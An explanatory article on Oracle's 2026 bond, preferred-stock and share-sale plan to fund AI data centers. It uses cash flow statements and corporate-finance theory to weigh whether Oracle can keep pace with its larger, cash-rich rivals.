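# Oracle's February 2026 fundraising and the cash flows of its larger rivals

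## What Oracle announced, and how to read a cash flow statement

Oracle is an American software company, known mainly for its databases. It is now building data centers for artificial intelligence on a scale that only a few much richer companies have attempted, largely with outside money. On 1 February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion within the year by borrowing and selling shares. Two days later the Semafor editor Liz Hoffman (2026) argued in *The AI race is getting monstrously expensive. Can Oracle afford it?* that Oracle was behaving like Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft without the businesses that had let those four pay for their own AI spending. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers because they build and run data centers on the largest scale. Much of the dispute is about whether Oracle is a hyperscaler or only spends like one, and much of the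 evidence is in the companies' cash flow statements.

### The February plan

The money was for new capacity that customers had already contracted to use. Oracle (2026) named six of these customers: the chip designers AMD and Nvidia, Facebook's owner Meta, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, the video app TikTok, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI. About half of the $45 billion to $50 billion would come from a single bond sale early in the year. The other half would come from equity, through a modest amount of mandatory convertible preferred stock and a program to sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares.

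The bonds are the simplest piece. Oracle pays interest on them and repays the principal on a fixed date. They are "senior unsecured," so in a bankruptcy their holders would collect before shareholders but could not seize any particular building or machine.

Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a fixed dividend for a few years and then automatically turns into common stock on a set date. Oracle never has to pay the money back, which is why it counts the sale as equity. Under the terms that Oracle (2026) filed with the US securities regulator, common shareholders generally get no dividend while any preferred dividend is overdue. According to the capital-markets publication IFR (2026), the stock carried a 6.5% dividend and a 25% conversion premium. The premium means, roughly, that holders share in a rise of Oracle's stock only after it has climbed 25%, though they bear the loss if it falls.

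In an at-the-market program, a company sells new shares on the exchange gradually, at the current market price, and can stop and start as it likes. Existing shareholders end up owning a smaller percentage of the company. IFR reports that Oracle's stock closed at $160.06 the day after the announcement. At that price, raising $20 billion would have meant selling about 125 million new shares on top of some 2.9 billion existing ones, an increase of a little over 4%.

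Oracle chose to raise some of the money by selling shares, although bonds are quicker, mostly because of its credit rating. Rating agencies call debt investment grade if they rate it BBB- (Baa3 on Moody's scale) or higher, and many bond funds can't hold anything lower. Fortune (2025) put Oracle in the BBB area, the bottom band of investment grade, while the four larger companies had ratings of AA or A, so Oracle had less room to fall before losing investment-grade status. Money from selling shares pays for construction without adding to the debt that the agencies worry about. Traders also price the risk through credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. Swap prices move every day, while ratings change slowly.

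As part of the plan, Oracle committed to keeping an investment-grade rating. It also said that after the first sale it "does not expect to issue additional bonds during calendar year 2026". This second statement is only an expectation, and it applies to bonds, not bank loans or leases, and only until 31 December. Oracle also listed things that could change its needs, including a customer's ability to fund its own commitments.

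Even so, investors had wanted something like this. IFR noted that Oracle had been noncommittal about how it would pay for its data centers, and Fortune (2026) quoted Bank of America analysts who called the lack of clarity about hyperscalers' borrowing "the key risk going into 2026." Oracle raised $30 billion from the bonds and the preferred stock within days of the announcement, but had sold no shares through the at-the-market program by 31 May, according to its audited annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026).

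### From databases to rented computers

Larry Ellison and two partners founded Oracle in 1977. It grew by selling database software, and later programs for accounting, payroll and supply chains, along with support contracts that customers renew every year. This business generates cash easily because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make. Ellison was slow to embrace cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet, and in 2008 called it "complete gibberish," as Bloomberg's *Oracle's Big Deals With OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel Cloud Turnaround* (2025) recalled. Oracle entered the market anyway, but its executives disagreed for years about whether the new unit should protect the database business or take on Amazon and Microsoft. Safra Catz, then chief executive, doubted the more ambitious plan because data centers cost a lot to run and earn lower margins, according to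 people who spoke to Bloomberg's reporters for Advisor Perspectives' *Oracle Rides Major Deals With OpenAI, Nvidia to Turn Around Cloud Business* (2025), and Oracle built on a small scale as a result.

Big customers changed her mind. Oracle was running thousands of Nvidia's AI chips for TikTok before ChatGPT came out, and in June 2024 OpenAI chose Oracle's cloud to supplement Microsoft's. In January 2025 Oracle joined Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers in the United States, and OpenAI later agreed to a further 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle's $300B Stargate Deal* reported the value of that agreement as $300 billion. Oracle's remaining performance obligations, meaning revenue under signed contracts that it has not yet recognized, rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. Oracle (2025) attributed the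 increase to four contracts with three customers, and forecast that yearly revenue from its cloud infrastructure would grow from $18 billion to $144 billion within four years. To earn that revenue, it first had to build the data centers. The financial-data firm Calcbench, in *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026), called this Oracle's first venture into a capital-intensive business.

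### Operating cash flow, capital expenditure and what is left

A cash flow statement sorts a company's cash flows into three groups. Operating cash flow is the money received from customers over a period, less cash paid for wages, rent, power, taxes and interest. Investing cash flow covers spending on things that last, mostly capital expenditure, or capex, which is cash paid for assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Financing cash flow covers dealings with lenders and shareholders, such as new bonds, repayments, share sales and dividends.

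Two simple sums come out of this:

Free cash flow = operating cash flow − capital expenditure

Capex ratio = capital expenditure ÷ operating cash flow

If the ratio is below 100%, the company is paying for its building with cash from its own business. Above 100%, it has to draw on savings or external financing (money from lenders or buyers of new shares).

Oracle's fiscal 2025, which ended on 31 May 2025, is a good year to practice on because the company crossed that line during it. The figures below come from Oracle's *Form 8-K* (2025), and the ratios are calculated from them.

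| $ million | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 18,673 | 20,821 |
| Capital expenditure | 6,866 | 21,215 |
| Free cash flow | 11,807 | −394 |
| Capex ratio | 37% | 102% |
| Depreciation | 3,129 | 3,867 |
| Net income (profit) | 10,467 | 12,443 |

Oracle's operating cash flow rose 12%, so the business did not get worse. But capex tripled, and trailing four-quarter free cash flow fell from $11.3 billion to $9.5 billion, then $5.8 billion, then just under zero.

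Oracle's free cash flow that year was minus $394 million, a small shortfall for a company with $57 billion in revenue. Free cash flow doesn't include dividends, and Oracle paid its shareholders $4.7 billion, so the total shortfall was about $5 billion. Oracle covered it by borrowing, with new debt exceeding repayments by about $5.6 billion. It finished the year with slightly more cash than it had at the start, so you can learn very little about the shortfall from its cash balance alone.

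Oracle rents data center space, and its lease payments don't count as capex in its cash flow statement. A company that rents its buildings therefore reports lower capex than one that puts up identical buildings itself. Rent on an ordinary lease comes out of operating cash flow. On a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit, the interest comes out of operating cash flow and the rest of the payment appears under financing. Lease commitments, which are payments promised on leases that the company has signed but that have not yet begun, appear in neither the cash flow statement nor the balance sheet.

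Customer prepayments have the opposite effect. Some of Oracle's AI customers pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips that will serve them. The cash counts as operating cash flow when it arrives, although Oracle still owes the customer years of computing. Oracle received $4.6 billion of large prepayments of this kind in fiscal 2026 and none in the two years before. Operating cash flow that includes them is real money, but it is not quite the same as a year's earnings from customers already served.

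### Why profit can rise while cash runs out

The last line of the table shows that Oracle's profit rose 19% in the year its free cash flow disappeared. Both figures are legitimate, because buying equipment affects profit and free cash flow differently.

Suppose a company buys a rack of servers for $6 million and expects it to last six years. It pays the $6 million on delivery, but its accountants spread the cost evenly, charging $1 million a year against profit. This charge is called depreciation. The rack rents for $1.5 million a year after power and staff, so in the first year the company reports a profit of $0.5 million and free cash flow of minus $4.5 million. Business is good, so in the second year it buys two more racks. Profit triples to $1.5 million, but free cash flow drops to minus $7.5 million because $4.5 million comes in and $12 million goes out. Faster growth therefore increases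 both the company's reported profit and its need for outside money.

Over its whole life each rack takes in $9 million and costs $6 million, so profit and cash both total $3 million (ignoring tax and interest). They reach that total only at the end of the six years, and only if somebody keeps renting the rack until then. The first year's profit therefore depends on a guess about whether the rack will still be rented in the sixth.

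Oracle assumes a life of six years for most of its servers and networking equipment. In fiscal 2025 it paid $21.2 billion for equipment and buildings and charged $3.9 billion of depreciation against profit. Nearly all of the difference will be charged in future years. Depreciation doesn't start until an asset is ready for use, which delays the charge further. Oracle had $16.5 billion of unfinished construction and undeployed equipment on its books at the end of May 2025, and $40.0 billion a year later.

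The gap between profit and cash then got much wider. In fiscal 2026 net income rose 37% to $17.1 billion, while free cash flow fell to minus $23.7 billion. Part of the profit increase came from a $2.7 billion gain on the sale of Oracle's stake in the chip designer Ampere. Without that gain, profit before tax would have risen 19% instead of 38%. Depreciation had almost doubled by then, to $7.6 billion, and it will rise much further as the unfinished data centers open. The pattern continued in the quarter from June to August 2026. Oracle (2026) reported earnings per share up 55%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) put free cash flow for the quarter at minus $5.4 billion.

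### Which year is "2026"?

Oracle's fiscal year runs from June to May and is named for the year in which it ends, so its fiscal 2026 began in June 2025. The February plan covers calendar 2026 and therefore spans two fiscal years, with January to May in fiscal 2026 and June to December in fiscal 2027. Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use the calendar year.

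Oracle's annual report shows $43 billion of new bonds in fiscal 2026, but only the $25 billion sold in February counts toward the plan. The other $18 billion dates from September 2025, before the plan existed. The total therefore doesn't mean that Oracle broke its promise to hold only one bond sale, worth about half of the planned $50 billion.

Oracle planned to raise up to $50 billion in calendar 2026. It had also told investors to expect $50 billion of capex, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% 'hyper growth'*, but that forecast was for the fiscal year ending in May, and actual capex came to $55.7 billion. Because the two sums cover different twelve-month periods, they don't show that Oracle was borrowing or selling shares to pay for all of its construction. Its business also brought in $32.0 billion of operating cash during fiscal 2026.

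Calcbench handles the mismatch by adding up quarters instead of using fiscal years. This works for Microsoft, whose quarters end at the same time as the other rivals'. Oracle's quarters end a month earlier, in February, May, August and November, so even a careful comparison of the five companies will cover slightly different periods.

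## Semafor's case that Oracle cannot afford the race

Hoffman published the column on 3 February, the day after Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds. It starts from the idea that building for AI has become so expensive that some companies can afford it and others can't. It runs to only a few hundred words and leaves some of the connections for the reader to make. Step by step, the argument goes roughly like this:

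1. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft own very profitable older businesses, and the cash from those businesses let them pour billions into AI with few complaints from investors.
2. Oracle has no business on that scale.
3. Oracle spends like a hyperscaler anyway, with the balance sheet of an old software company and shareholders who expect it to behave like one.
4. Oracle owes more than its reported debt, because it has also promised $248 billion of lease payments that it could not safely miss.
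5. OpenAI, Oracle's biggest customer, has to raise money from investors before it can pay.
6. For Oracle, then, the game "may already be too expensive to play."

Hoffman wrote "may" and did not predict that Oracle would default. His main point is that Oracle lacks a cash-generating business. The leases and OpenAI add to the problem, because Oracle has to pay the rent whatever happens and can't be sure that OpenAI, its biggest customer, will have the money to cover it.

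Hoffman's evidence about OpenAI was Oracle's post on X the day before. News reports had suggested that Nvidia might back out of a promised $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Oracle replied that it was confident in OpenAI's ability "to raise funds and meet its commitments," and Hoffman pointed out that Oracle had talked about raising money, not making it. One verb is weak evidence, especially since Oracle mentioned the commitments too. But *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had about $20 billion in revenue and over $1 trillion in obligations. It's hard to see how sales alone could have covered those obligations.

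The claim about Oracle's balance sheet and its shareholders is vaguer, but the accounts give it some support. Lichtenberg and Roytburg put Oracle's debt at roughly $100 billion before the February bond sale, which is about five times its operating income for fiscal 2026. Operating income is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including depreciation but not interest or tax. Meta and Amazon each ended 2025 with long-term debt of less than one year's operating income. Shareholders in mature software companies are used to regular dividends, and Oracle has kept paying them. In September 2026 it declared its usual 50 cents a share, about $1.5 billion in total, while reporting negative free cash flow for the quarter (Oracle 2026).

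Hoffman included the best evidence against the column in a short passage headed "Room for Disagreement." Investors had just placed a record $129 billion of orders for Oracle's bonds, so lenders evidently didn't think the race was too expensive. This is a fair point, but the orders only show that investors wanted those bonds at that price, and Oracle will have to raise more money. Hoffman also noted that the price of insuring Oracle's debt had risen sharply and that some earlier bondholders were suing the company.

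### The businesses that Oracle lacks

Hoffman referred to the rivals' "cash-cow businesses" without naming the businesses or giving their size. Alphabet's is advertising on Google search and YouTube, and Meta's is advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's are Windows and Office, and Amazon's are its retail business and its cloud division, AWS.

Each of the four companies reports operating income, but not cash flow, for its main divisions, or segments. Operating income is therefore the closest available measure of a segment's cash flow. It tends to be lower than cash flow because depreciation is deducted from it. Meta, for example, had $83.3 billion of operating income in 2025 and $115.8 billion of operating cash flow.

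The table shows October to December 2025, the only period with segment figures for all four rivals, alongside a full year. Meta (2026) and Amazon (2026) published their own figures. Alphabet's quarterly figure comes from the tables in James Sharp's *Alphabet announces Q4 fiscal year 2025 results*, and its annual figure from Verdict's *Alphabet Q4 2025 results*. Microsoft's figures come from OpenCapital's *Operating income*, a data page that matches Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* for July to September. Oracle's come from the results it announced in June (Oracle, 2026).

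| Operating income, $ billion | October–December 2025 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: Google Services (search, YouTube, other ads, subscriptions, devices) | 40.1 | 129 (whole company) |
| Meta: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger | 30.8 | 102.5 |
| Amazon: retail and AWS | 25.0 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft: the Office and Windows segments | 24.4 | 92.1 |
| Oracle: whole company | 6.1 (March–May 2026) | 20.6 (year to May 2026) |

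The last three months of the year are the strongest for retail and advertising, so the quarterly column overstates what Alphabet, Meta and Amazon typically earn. The annual column is a fairer comparison, and it shows that the smallest of the four still earned almost four times as much as all of Oracle. Microsoft's row excludes the segment that contains Azure, its cloud business. Including that segment, Microsoft earned $155.2 billion in its fiscal 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), seven and a half times Oracle's total for nearly the same twelve months.

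Oracle's nearest equivalent is its traditional software business, which had revenue of $24.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if that software had cost nothing to write, sell or support, it would have earned less than a quarter of what Meta's apps did. Oracle took in another $15.9 billion from cloud applications (programs that customers use over the internet). The combined $40.4 billion, with no costs deducted, is about half of Amazon's operating income.

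A business of Meta's size can also absorb large losses. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division lost $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly as much as all of Oracle earned, and the company still reported $83.3 billion of operating income.

The rivals' older businesses are also growing faster. Meta's advertising revenue rose 22% in 2025, and revenue in Microsoft's Office segment rose 14% in April to June 2026. Oracle's software revenue fell 1% in fiscal 2026 and 3% in the following quarter. Oracle attributes this to customers moving to its cloud products, which is partly right, but software and cloud applications together grew by only about 3%. Oracle's growth is in cloud infrastructure, the business that requires all the construction. Cloud infrastructure revenue overtook traditional software revenue in the summer of 2026, at $7.4 billion against $5.5 billion.

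Hoffman was right about the difference in scale, but Amazon fits his argument less well. AWS, which builds data centers and rents out the computers inside them, supplied $45.6 billion of Amazon's $80 billion in operating income. It kept 35 cents of each dollar of sales as operating income, while the rest of Amazon kept about 6 cents. Much of Amazon's operating income therefore comes from an earlier generation of the business Oracle is now trying to build. This gives Oracle some reason for hope, since it shows that renting out computers can become very profitable, but Oracle still has to pay the bills that arrive before those profits do.

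### Others with the same worry

Some investors were already watching Oracle months before the February plan. In October 2025, Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told Fortune about checking the price of insuring Oracle's debt first thing every morning. Shalett said doubts about Oracle's ability to pay would be "an early indication" that people were getting nervous. Lichtenberg and Roytburg repeated the remark in February because Oracle stood out among the big data center builders for how much it had borrowed.

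Shalett was using Oracle as a gauge of anxiety about AI, which is a weaker claim than Hoffman's. The weakest borrower in a group is useful to watch because investors will usually lose confidence in it first. But that can happen simply because they have lost confidence in AI, even if nothing has changed at Oracle.

Lichtenberg and Roytburg added two reasons of their own. Oracle increasingly depended on OpenAI, a private company that doesn't have to disclose its finances to investors. Shortages of labor and equipment were also delaying some of Oracle's data centers and the revenue from them. Delays hurt a borrower more than a company spending its own savings, because the borrower owes interest whether or not the data center is open.

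By June, Oracle's annual revenue had reached a record $67.4 billion. Constellation Research's *Oracle delivers strong Q4, but AI infrastructure kills free cash flow* called the cost of that growth "steep," citing the year's negative free cash flow. One such year doesn't establish whether Oracle could afford that cost, since any company that builds ahead of its revenue will have one.

### Does a company need its own cash?

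The weak point in the argument is the step from Oracle's lack of internal cash to the conclusion that it cannot afford the race. Electric utilities, airlines and most homeowners have bought things they could not have paid for out of income, which doesn't mean they couldn't afford them. The conclusion about Oracle holds only if outside money costs it significantly more than its rivals' money costs them, or if lenders and investors might stop supplying it.

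Cash from a company's own business also has a cost. Meta could have given the money it spends on chips to its shareholders to invest elsewhere. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in an idealized market, with no taxes, no bankruptcy costs and everyone equally well informed, a project is worth the same however a company pays for it. Hoffman's argument would fail in that market, so it holds only if real markets differ from the ideal one in ways that hurt Oracle.

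Suppose first that Oracle's only disadvantage is that it pays a higher rate for its money. Two companies each buy the $6 million rack of servers from earlier, which brings in $1.5 million a year for six years. One pays 6% a year for its money and the other pays 9% (both rates are invented). In today's money, the first gains about $1.4 million and the second about $0.7 million. The higher rate roughly halves the gain, but both companies should still buy the rack.

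If competition then pushes the rent down to $1.3 million a year, the company that raises money at 6% still gains about $0.4 million, while the one that raises it at 9% loses about $0.2 million on the same machine with the same customer. The first company also has good reason to keep buying racks, which is likely to push the rent down further. This is probably the best reading of "too expensive to play." Oracle could have sound projects and willing lenders and still lose if rivals with cheaper money compete away the margin it needs. Long fixed-price contracts would protect it while they last.

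If investors stopped funding Oracle, the $25 billion from February would be safe, because lenders can't demand ordinary bonds back early just because they have changed their minds. The risk is to the money Oracle still has to raise. In June it said it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, and by the end of August it had sold $20 billion of shares toward that total. A half-finished data center earns nothing, so a company that loses funding midway may be worse off than one that never started. Meta or Microsoft could slow down and use the next few months' revenue to finish what they had begun, but Oracle has much less room to do this.

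### Why investors mark down a company that sells shares

*Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf, 1984) gives a well-known reason to expect outside money, and shares in particular, to cost more than a company's own cash. Managers know more about their company than outsiders do. If they act for the existing shareholders, they will be reluctant to sell new shares for less than they think the shares are worth. Investors know this, so they treat a share sale as a hint that the shares are overpriced.

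A made-up example shows how this can stop a good project. Investors think a company's existing business is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $50 million, and only the managers know which. The company has no spare cash but could build a data center that would cost $100 million and be worth $110 million.

Suppose the company would sell shares to build the project in either case. Investors would then value the existing shares at the average, $110 million including the gain on the project, and would want about 48% of the company for their $100 million. If the business is really worth $150 million, the existing shareholders would keep 52% of a company worth $260 million, or $136 million, when they could have had $150 million by doing nothing. The managers therefore turn the project down, even though it would have made $10 million.

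Investors can make the same calculation and conclude that only the weaker company would sell shares, so they value the old shares at $60 million when they see a sale. With $100 million in cash, the stronger company would have built the data center without outside money, and its shareholders would have kept the whole gain.

Bonds cause less of this trouble because a lender gets a fixed repayment and doesn't much care whether the company is worth a lot or a little more than it owes. Companies should therefore spend their own cash first, borrow second and sell shares last, which Myers called the pecking order. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft built up their AI businesses mostly with their own cash. Oracle planned to raise about half of its money by selling shares, chiefly to protect its credit rating, so it had good reason to expect a markdown.

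It's less clear that it got one. When trading opened after the announcement, Oracle's stock rose by about 2%. It fell only after the noon post about OpenAI, and lost more than 3% the next day, according to Lichtenberg and Roytburg. Investors seem to have been worried about a customer rather than suspicious of the share sale, although two days of trading in one stock isn't enough evidence to be sure. The timing also doesn't suggest that managers were cashing in on an inflated price, because the stock had already lost more than half its value since September.

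The suspicion that Myers and Majluf described is strongest when outsiders can't tell a company with good projects from one with overpriced shares. Investors could see why Oracle needed the money from its accounts, the customers it had named, and the contract sizes it had published. But they still had to guess how profitable the contracts would be and whether OpenAI would honor its own.

### Four questions of fact

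Theory gives a reason to expect that Oracle pays more for its money, without giving any idea of how much more. Hoffman's conclusion therefore depends on facts about the companies:

1. How much of its building does each of the five pay for with cash from its own business? The argument assumes a wide gap between Oracle and the rest, and it loses much of its force if the rivals have started to need outside money too.
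2. On what terms does Oracle get its outside money, and could the supply dry up? If it pays only slightly more than its rivals and lenders keep coming back, its lack of a cash cow is a handicap that it can live with.
3. Should the lease commitments count as debt? At $248 billion they were about two and a half times Oracle's borrowing when Hoffman wrote, so the answer changes how indebted the company looks more than any single bond sale could.
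4. Will the customers pay, in full and on time? If they do, Oracle can repay what it borrows out of the contracts themselves. If OpenAI can't, Oracle will still owe its lenders and landlords, and it has no other business large enough to pay them.

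## Two replies: contracts can replace cash, and the rivals are no different

People who disagree with Hoffman make two different arguments. Oracle and its supporters accept that it has no cash cow but argue that it doesn't need one, because customers have already signed contracts for the data centers. Observers of the whole sector argue that the four rivals were heading toward the same cash shortage and Oracle reached it first.

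### Building to order

A company that builds with borrowed money risks building something nobody wants. Oracle replies that it builds to order, and in February it described its fundraising as a way to meet "contracted demand."

Oracle's executives had explained this at greater length in December 2025, on a call with analysts that The Stack reported. Doug Kehring, then the finance chief, said most of Oracle's capex went on equipment, because landlords provided the land, buildings and power. Oracle paid no rent until a landlord handed over a finished data center. It bought the chips very late, so it could start charging the customer soon after paying for them. Some customers might bring their own chips, and some suppliers might lease chips to Oracle instead of selling them. Kehring said these arrangements would let Oracle "borrow substantially less than most people are modeling." Some analysts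 expected it to need more than $100 billion. CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings* reports that co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told them to expect less, and perhaps much less.

By March 2026 the claim was stronger. Oracle (2026) said most of the AI contracts it had added that quarter would require no extra fundraising, because customers would either pay for the chips in advance or supply them. Kehring called this "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle," and Magouyrk said it let Oracle keep expanding "without any negative cash flow," as Gerut reported. If customers pay for the hardware, their money in effect replaces the cash an established business would provide. In September Oracle said another $30 billion of new contracts had not changed its fundraising plans either.

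Magouyrk also said in December that Oracle doesn't "incur any expenses" for large data centers until they are operational. This is roughly true in accounting terms, since depreciation doesn't start until then, but Oracle spends the cash earlier.

The promise of no extra fundraising also covers only the newer contracts. Oracle already had $523 billion of its $664 billion backlog by the end of November 2025. In June, Oracle (2026) put prepaid and customer-supplied hardware at $75 billion but expected to raise about $40 billion more in fiscal 2027. According to The Next Web, Oracle also forecast about $70 billion of net capex for that year, with reported capex $20 billion to $25 billion higher because of prepayments for components. Customers' money has therefore reduced Oracle's need for outside money, but Oracle still needs some.

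Magouyrk's forecast about the total has held up so far. Since that December call, Oracle has raised $50 billion from bonds, preferred stock and ordinary shares. The rest of the June plan would bring the total to about $70 billion by May 2027.

### Pipelines and power plants

Borrowing against a signed contract is an old practice. A company that wants to build a gas pipeline first finds shippers who will pay for space in it for 15 or 20 years, whether or not they use the space. A power plant developer signs a similar contract with an electric utility. Banks will then lend most of the construction cost to a new company whose only business is the project.

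Lenders base the size of the loan on the contract's income. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and its contract brings in $100 million a year for 20 years, after running costs. To leave a cushion, the bank sets the yearly loan payment at $77 million, which the income covers 1.3 times. At 6% interest, 20 such payments repay a loan of about $880 million. The owners have to find only the other $120 million, so it would be odd to say they couldn't afford the plant.

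This is Oracle's best argument, and I think most bankers would agree, but it depends on who the customer is and how long the asset lasts.

A utility with a captive market will almost certainly still be paying to use a pipeline in 20 years. Oracle's biggest customer, OpenAI, has to raise money from investors to meet its commitments, though Meta is more like the utility. A pipeline is also useful for decades, while Oracle expects its servers to last six years. Oracle's site leases run much longer than that, and Lichtenberg and Roytburg report that it expects to sublet many of the sites for shorter periods than its own leases.

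Pipeline debt is also structured differently from Oracle's. A separate company usually borrows the money, so if the shippers default, the lenders take the pipeline and the parent company doesn't have to repay them. Oracle's February bonds are a claim on Oracle as a whole. This makes the bondholders safer, because the software business can help repay them, but it also means one bad contract can hurt the rest of the company.

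### Bank of America and Dan Ives

Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee, credit analysts at Bank of America, liked the plan for a narrower reason. Oracle had given an amount and a date, which they thought removed the uncertainty about its bond sales for the year and helped the whole market. Bond investors had been nervous because they didn't know how much the hyperscalers would borrow or when, and large sales of new bonds push down the price of existing ones. As evidence, the analysts noted that the extra yield on Meta's bonds fell by about 0.03 percentage points that Monday. They also thought investors had already allowed for up to $300 billion of hyperscaler bonds, so only a much larger amount would surprise them.

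Investors who know when Oracle will borrow still don't know whether it can repay, and their certainty about the timing was temporary. In June Oracle repeated that it expected no more debt in calendar 2026. Since share sales have supplied only half of the $40 billion planned for fiscal 2027, any new borrowing under that plan should come between January and May 2027. Shareholders could still be surprised, too. The Next Web reports that the stock fell 7% after hours in June on news of the $40 billion and of capex well above Oracle's forecast.

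Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Wedbush Securities and a well-known optimist, took the fundraising as a sign that Oracle was "doubling down on its AI efforts," according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up*. This doesn't answer Hoffman's column, because Hoffman never doubted Oracle's ambition. Ives also acknowledged that investors had worried for months about whether Oracle could complete its data centers. Other analysts praised the mix of debt and equity, which is more relevant because that balance protects the credit rating. Melissa Otto of S&P Global Visible Alpha was less comfortable, telling Gerut in March that Oracle's debt was three to four times its equity and that the hyperscalers' balance sheets were very good "with the exception of Oracle."

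### Modigliani and Miller's argument

The most general argument for Oracle is Modigliani and Miller's result that, in an idealized market, where a company gets its money doesn't affect its value. Their proof, in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958), assumes that investors can borrow for themselves.

Suppose two companies have identical data centers and each earns $10 million a year. The first has no debt, and its shares are worth $100 million. The second owes $50 million at 5% interest, and investors value its shares at $60 million, so its debt and shares together are worth $110 million. Someone who owns a tenth of the second company's shares has $6 million invested and receives $0.75 million a year, a tenth of the earnings left after interest. They could sell those shares, borrow $5 million at 5%, and buy a tenth of the first company for $10 million.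 Their income after interest would still be $0.75 million, and they would have $1 million left over. Investors would keep making this trade until the two companies were worth the same.

The same reasoning applies to a company's own cash. If Meta spends $1 billion of cash on a data center, its shareholders give up a $1 billion dividend. They would be just as well off if Meta paid the dividend and sold $1 billion of new shares to fund the data center. On this reasoning, the only question about Oracle would be whether its contracts were good.

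This result doesn't fully hold in real markets, for several reasons. Financial distress is expensive: a company that runs short of cash may have to abandon half-built sites, sell assets cheaply or lose customers. A downgrade below investment grade could abruptly shrink the pool of lenders. Managers also know more than investors, the problem Myers and Majluf described. All of these hurt Oracle more than its rivals. Taxes, however, favor borrowing, because companies can generally deduct interest, but not dividends, from taxable profit. At the US federal rate of 21%, $100 of deductible interest saves $21 of tax.

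If OpenAI can't pay, its contracts are bad investments for Microsoft as well as Oracle, however they fund them. But Microsoft could absorb the loss, while Oracle might face the distress costs that Modigliani and Miller assumed away. Fortune (2026) made a similar point in February, noting that Oracle had borrowed and built without waiting for OpenAI to raise its next round.

### Only a matter of timing

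The other reply to Hoffman is that the rivals' capex is growing faster than their cash. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' combined operating cash flow rose 29% while their capex doubled, according to 李 (2026), in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*. At those rates, capex as a share of operating cash flow grows by about 55% a year, so a company that starts at 42% passes 100% in two years. A large operating cash flow delays that moment but can't prevent it unless spending slows or the cash starts growing faster.

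There were signs of this when Hoffman wrote. Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted in February that free cash flow over the previous twelve months had fallen at all of the five companies except Meta, and that Alphabet as well as Oracle had begun to borrow. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported in late October that the five companies' combined capex had exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011.

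The combined shortfall of $14 billion includes Oracle, whose own shortfall was roughly $19 billion from December 2025 to August 2026, the nearest match to those nine months. So the other four together probably still had a small surplus.

They also had more room to cut other spending. Alphabet and Meta spent $66.5 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Oracle had no comparable spending to cut. Magzter's *BIG TECH REINING IN STAKE BUYBACKS TO FUND AI RACE* quoted Robert Schiffman of Bloomberg Intelligence, who said the reduction in buybacks was about the best use of capital and not "a lack of financial flexibility." But he said this before Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative.

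The rivals can also live with worse results. Dan Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, said in Reuters' *Tech leaders boost AI spending but Alphabets cash flow wins investor favor* that companies with stronger cash flow can tolerate lower returns on AI infrastructure. Oracle would have to find another tenant for extra capacity, while Mark Zuckerberg said in the same article that if Meta built too much, it would take some losses and "grow into" the excess.

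### Earnings or free cash flow?

Perhaps none of this matters much to shareholders. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told clients in October that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share and free cash flow). That is sensible, because free cash flow makes any company that is building fast look bad. If Schilsky is right, Oracle can keep selling shares at decent prices as long as its earnings rise. It sold $20 billion of them over the summer.

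Jason Lemire, chief investment officer at Bold Wealth Partners, had taken a different view in July, telling Fortune (2026) that fundraising, rising debt and negative cash flow were making the companies riskier. Alphabet's shares had just fallen more than 7% in a day after it reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since going public in 2004, even though its cloud revenue had risen 82%. Meta's shares fell 7.5% after its free cash flow dropped 91%, according to UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade*.

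These falls don't clearly favor Lemire, because Alphabet raised its capex forecast on the same day. Higher capex means more depreciation later, so an investor who cared only about earnings also had a reason to sell.

Earnings per share depend partly on cash. 李 reports that, by the bank ING's calculation, buybacks added about 2% a year to Alphabet's earnings per share between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025. A company with no spare cash left loses that boost, and one that sells new shares divides its profit among more owners. Schilsky's point also applies more to shareholders than to lenders, who need Oracle to pay them in cash.

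### Why the replies don't add up to one defense

The two replies conflict. Oracle's defenders say that it is safe because its customers will pay. The timing argument implies only that Oracle's rivals will need outside money too. If that's correct, Oracle's position becomes harder, because five companies would be competing for that money instead of one. Axios cites projections from Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan analysts of up to $1.5 trillion in new technology debt over the next few years, which a BNY Mellon strategist warned could push up borrowing costs. A cash squeeze at Meta, one of Oracle's named customers, would also weaken one of the contracts that Oracle is relying on.

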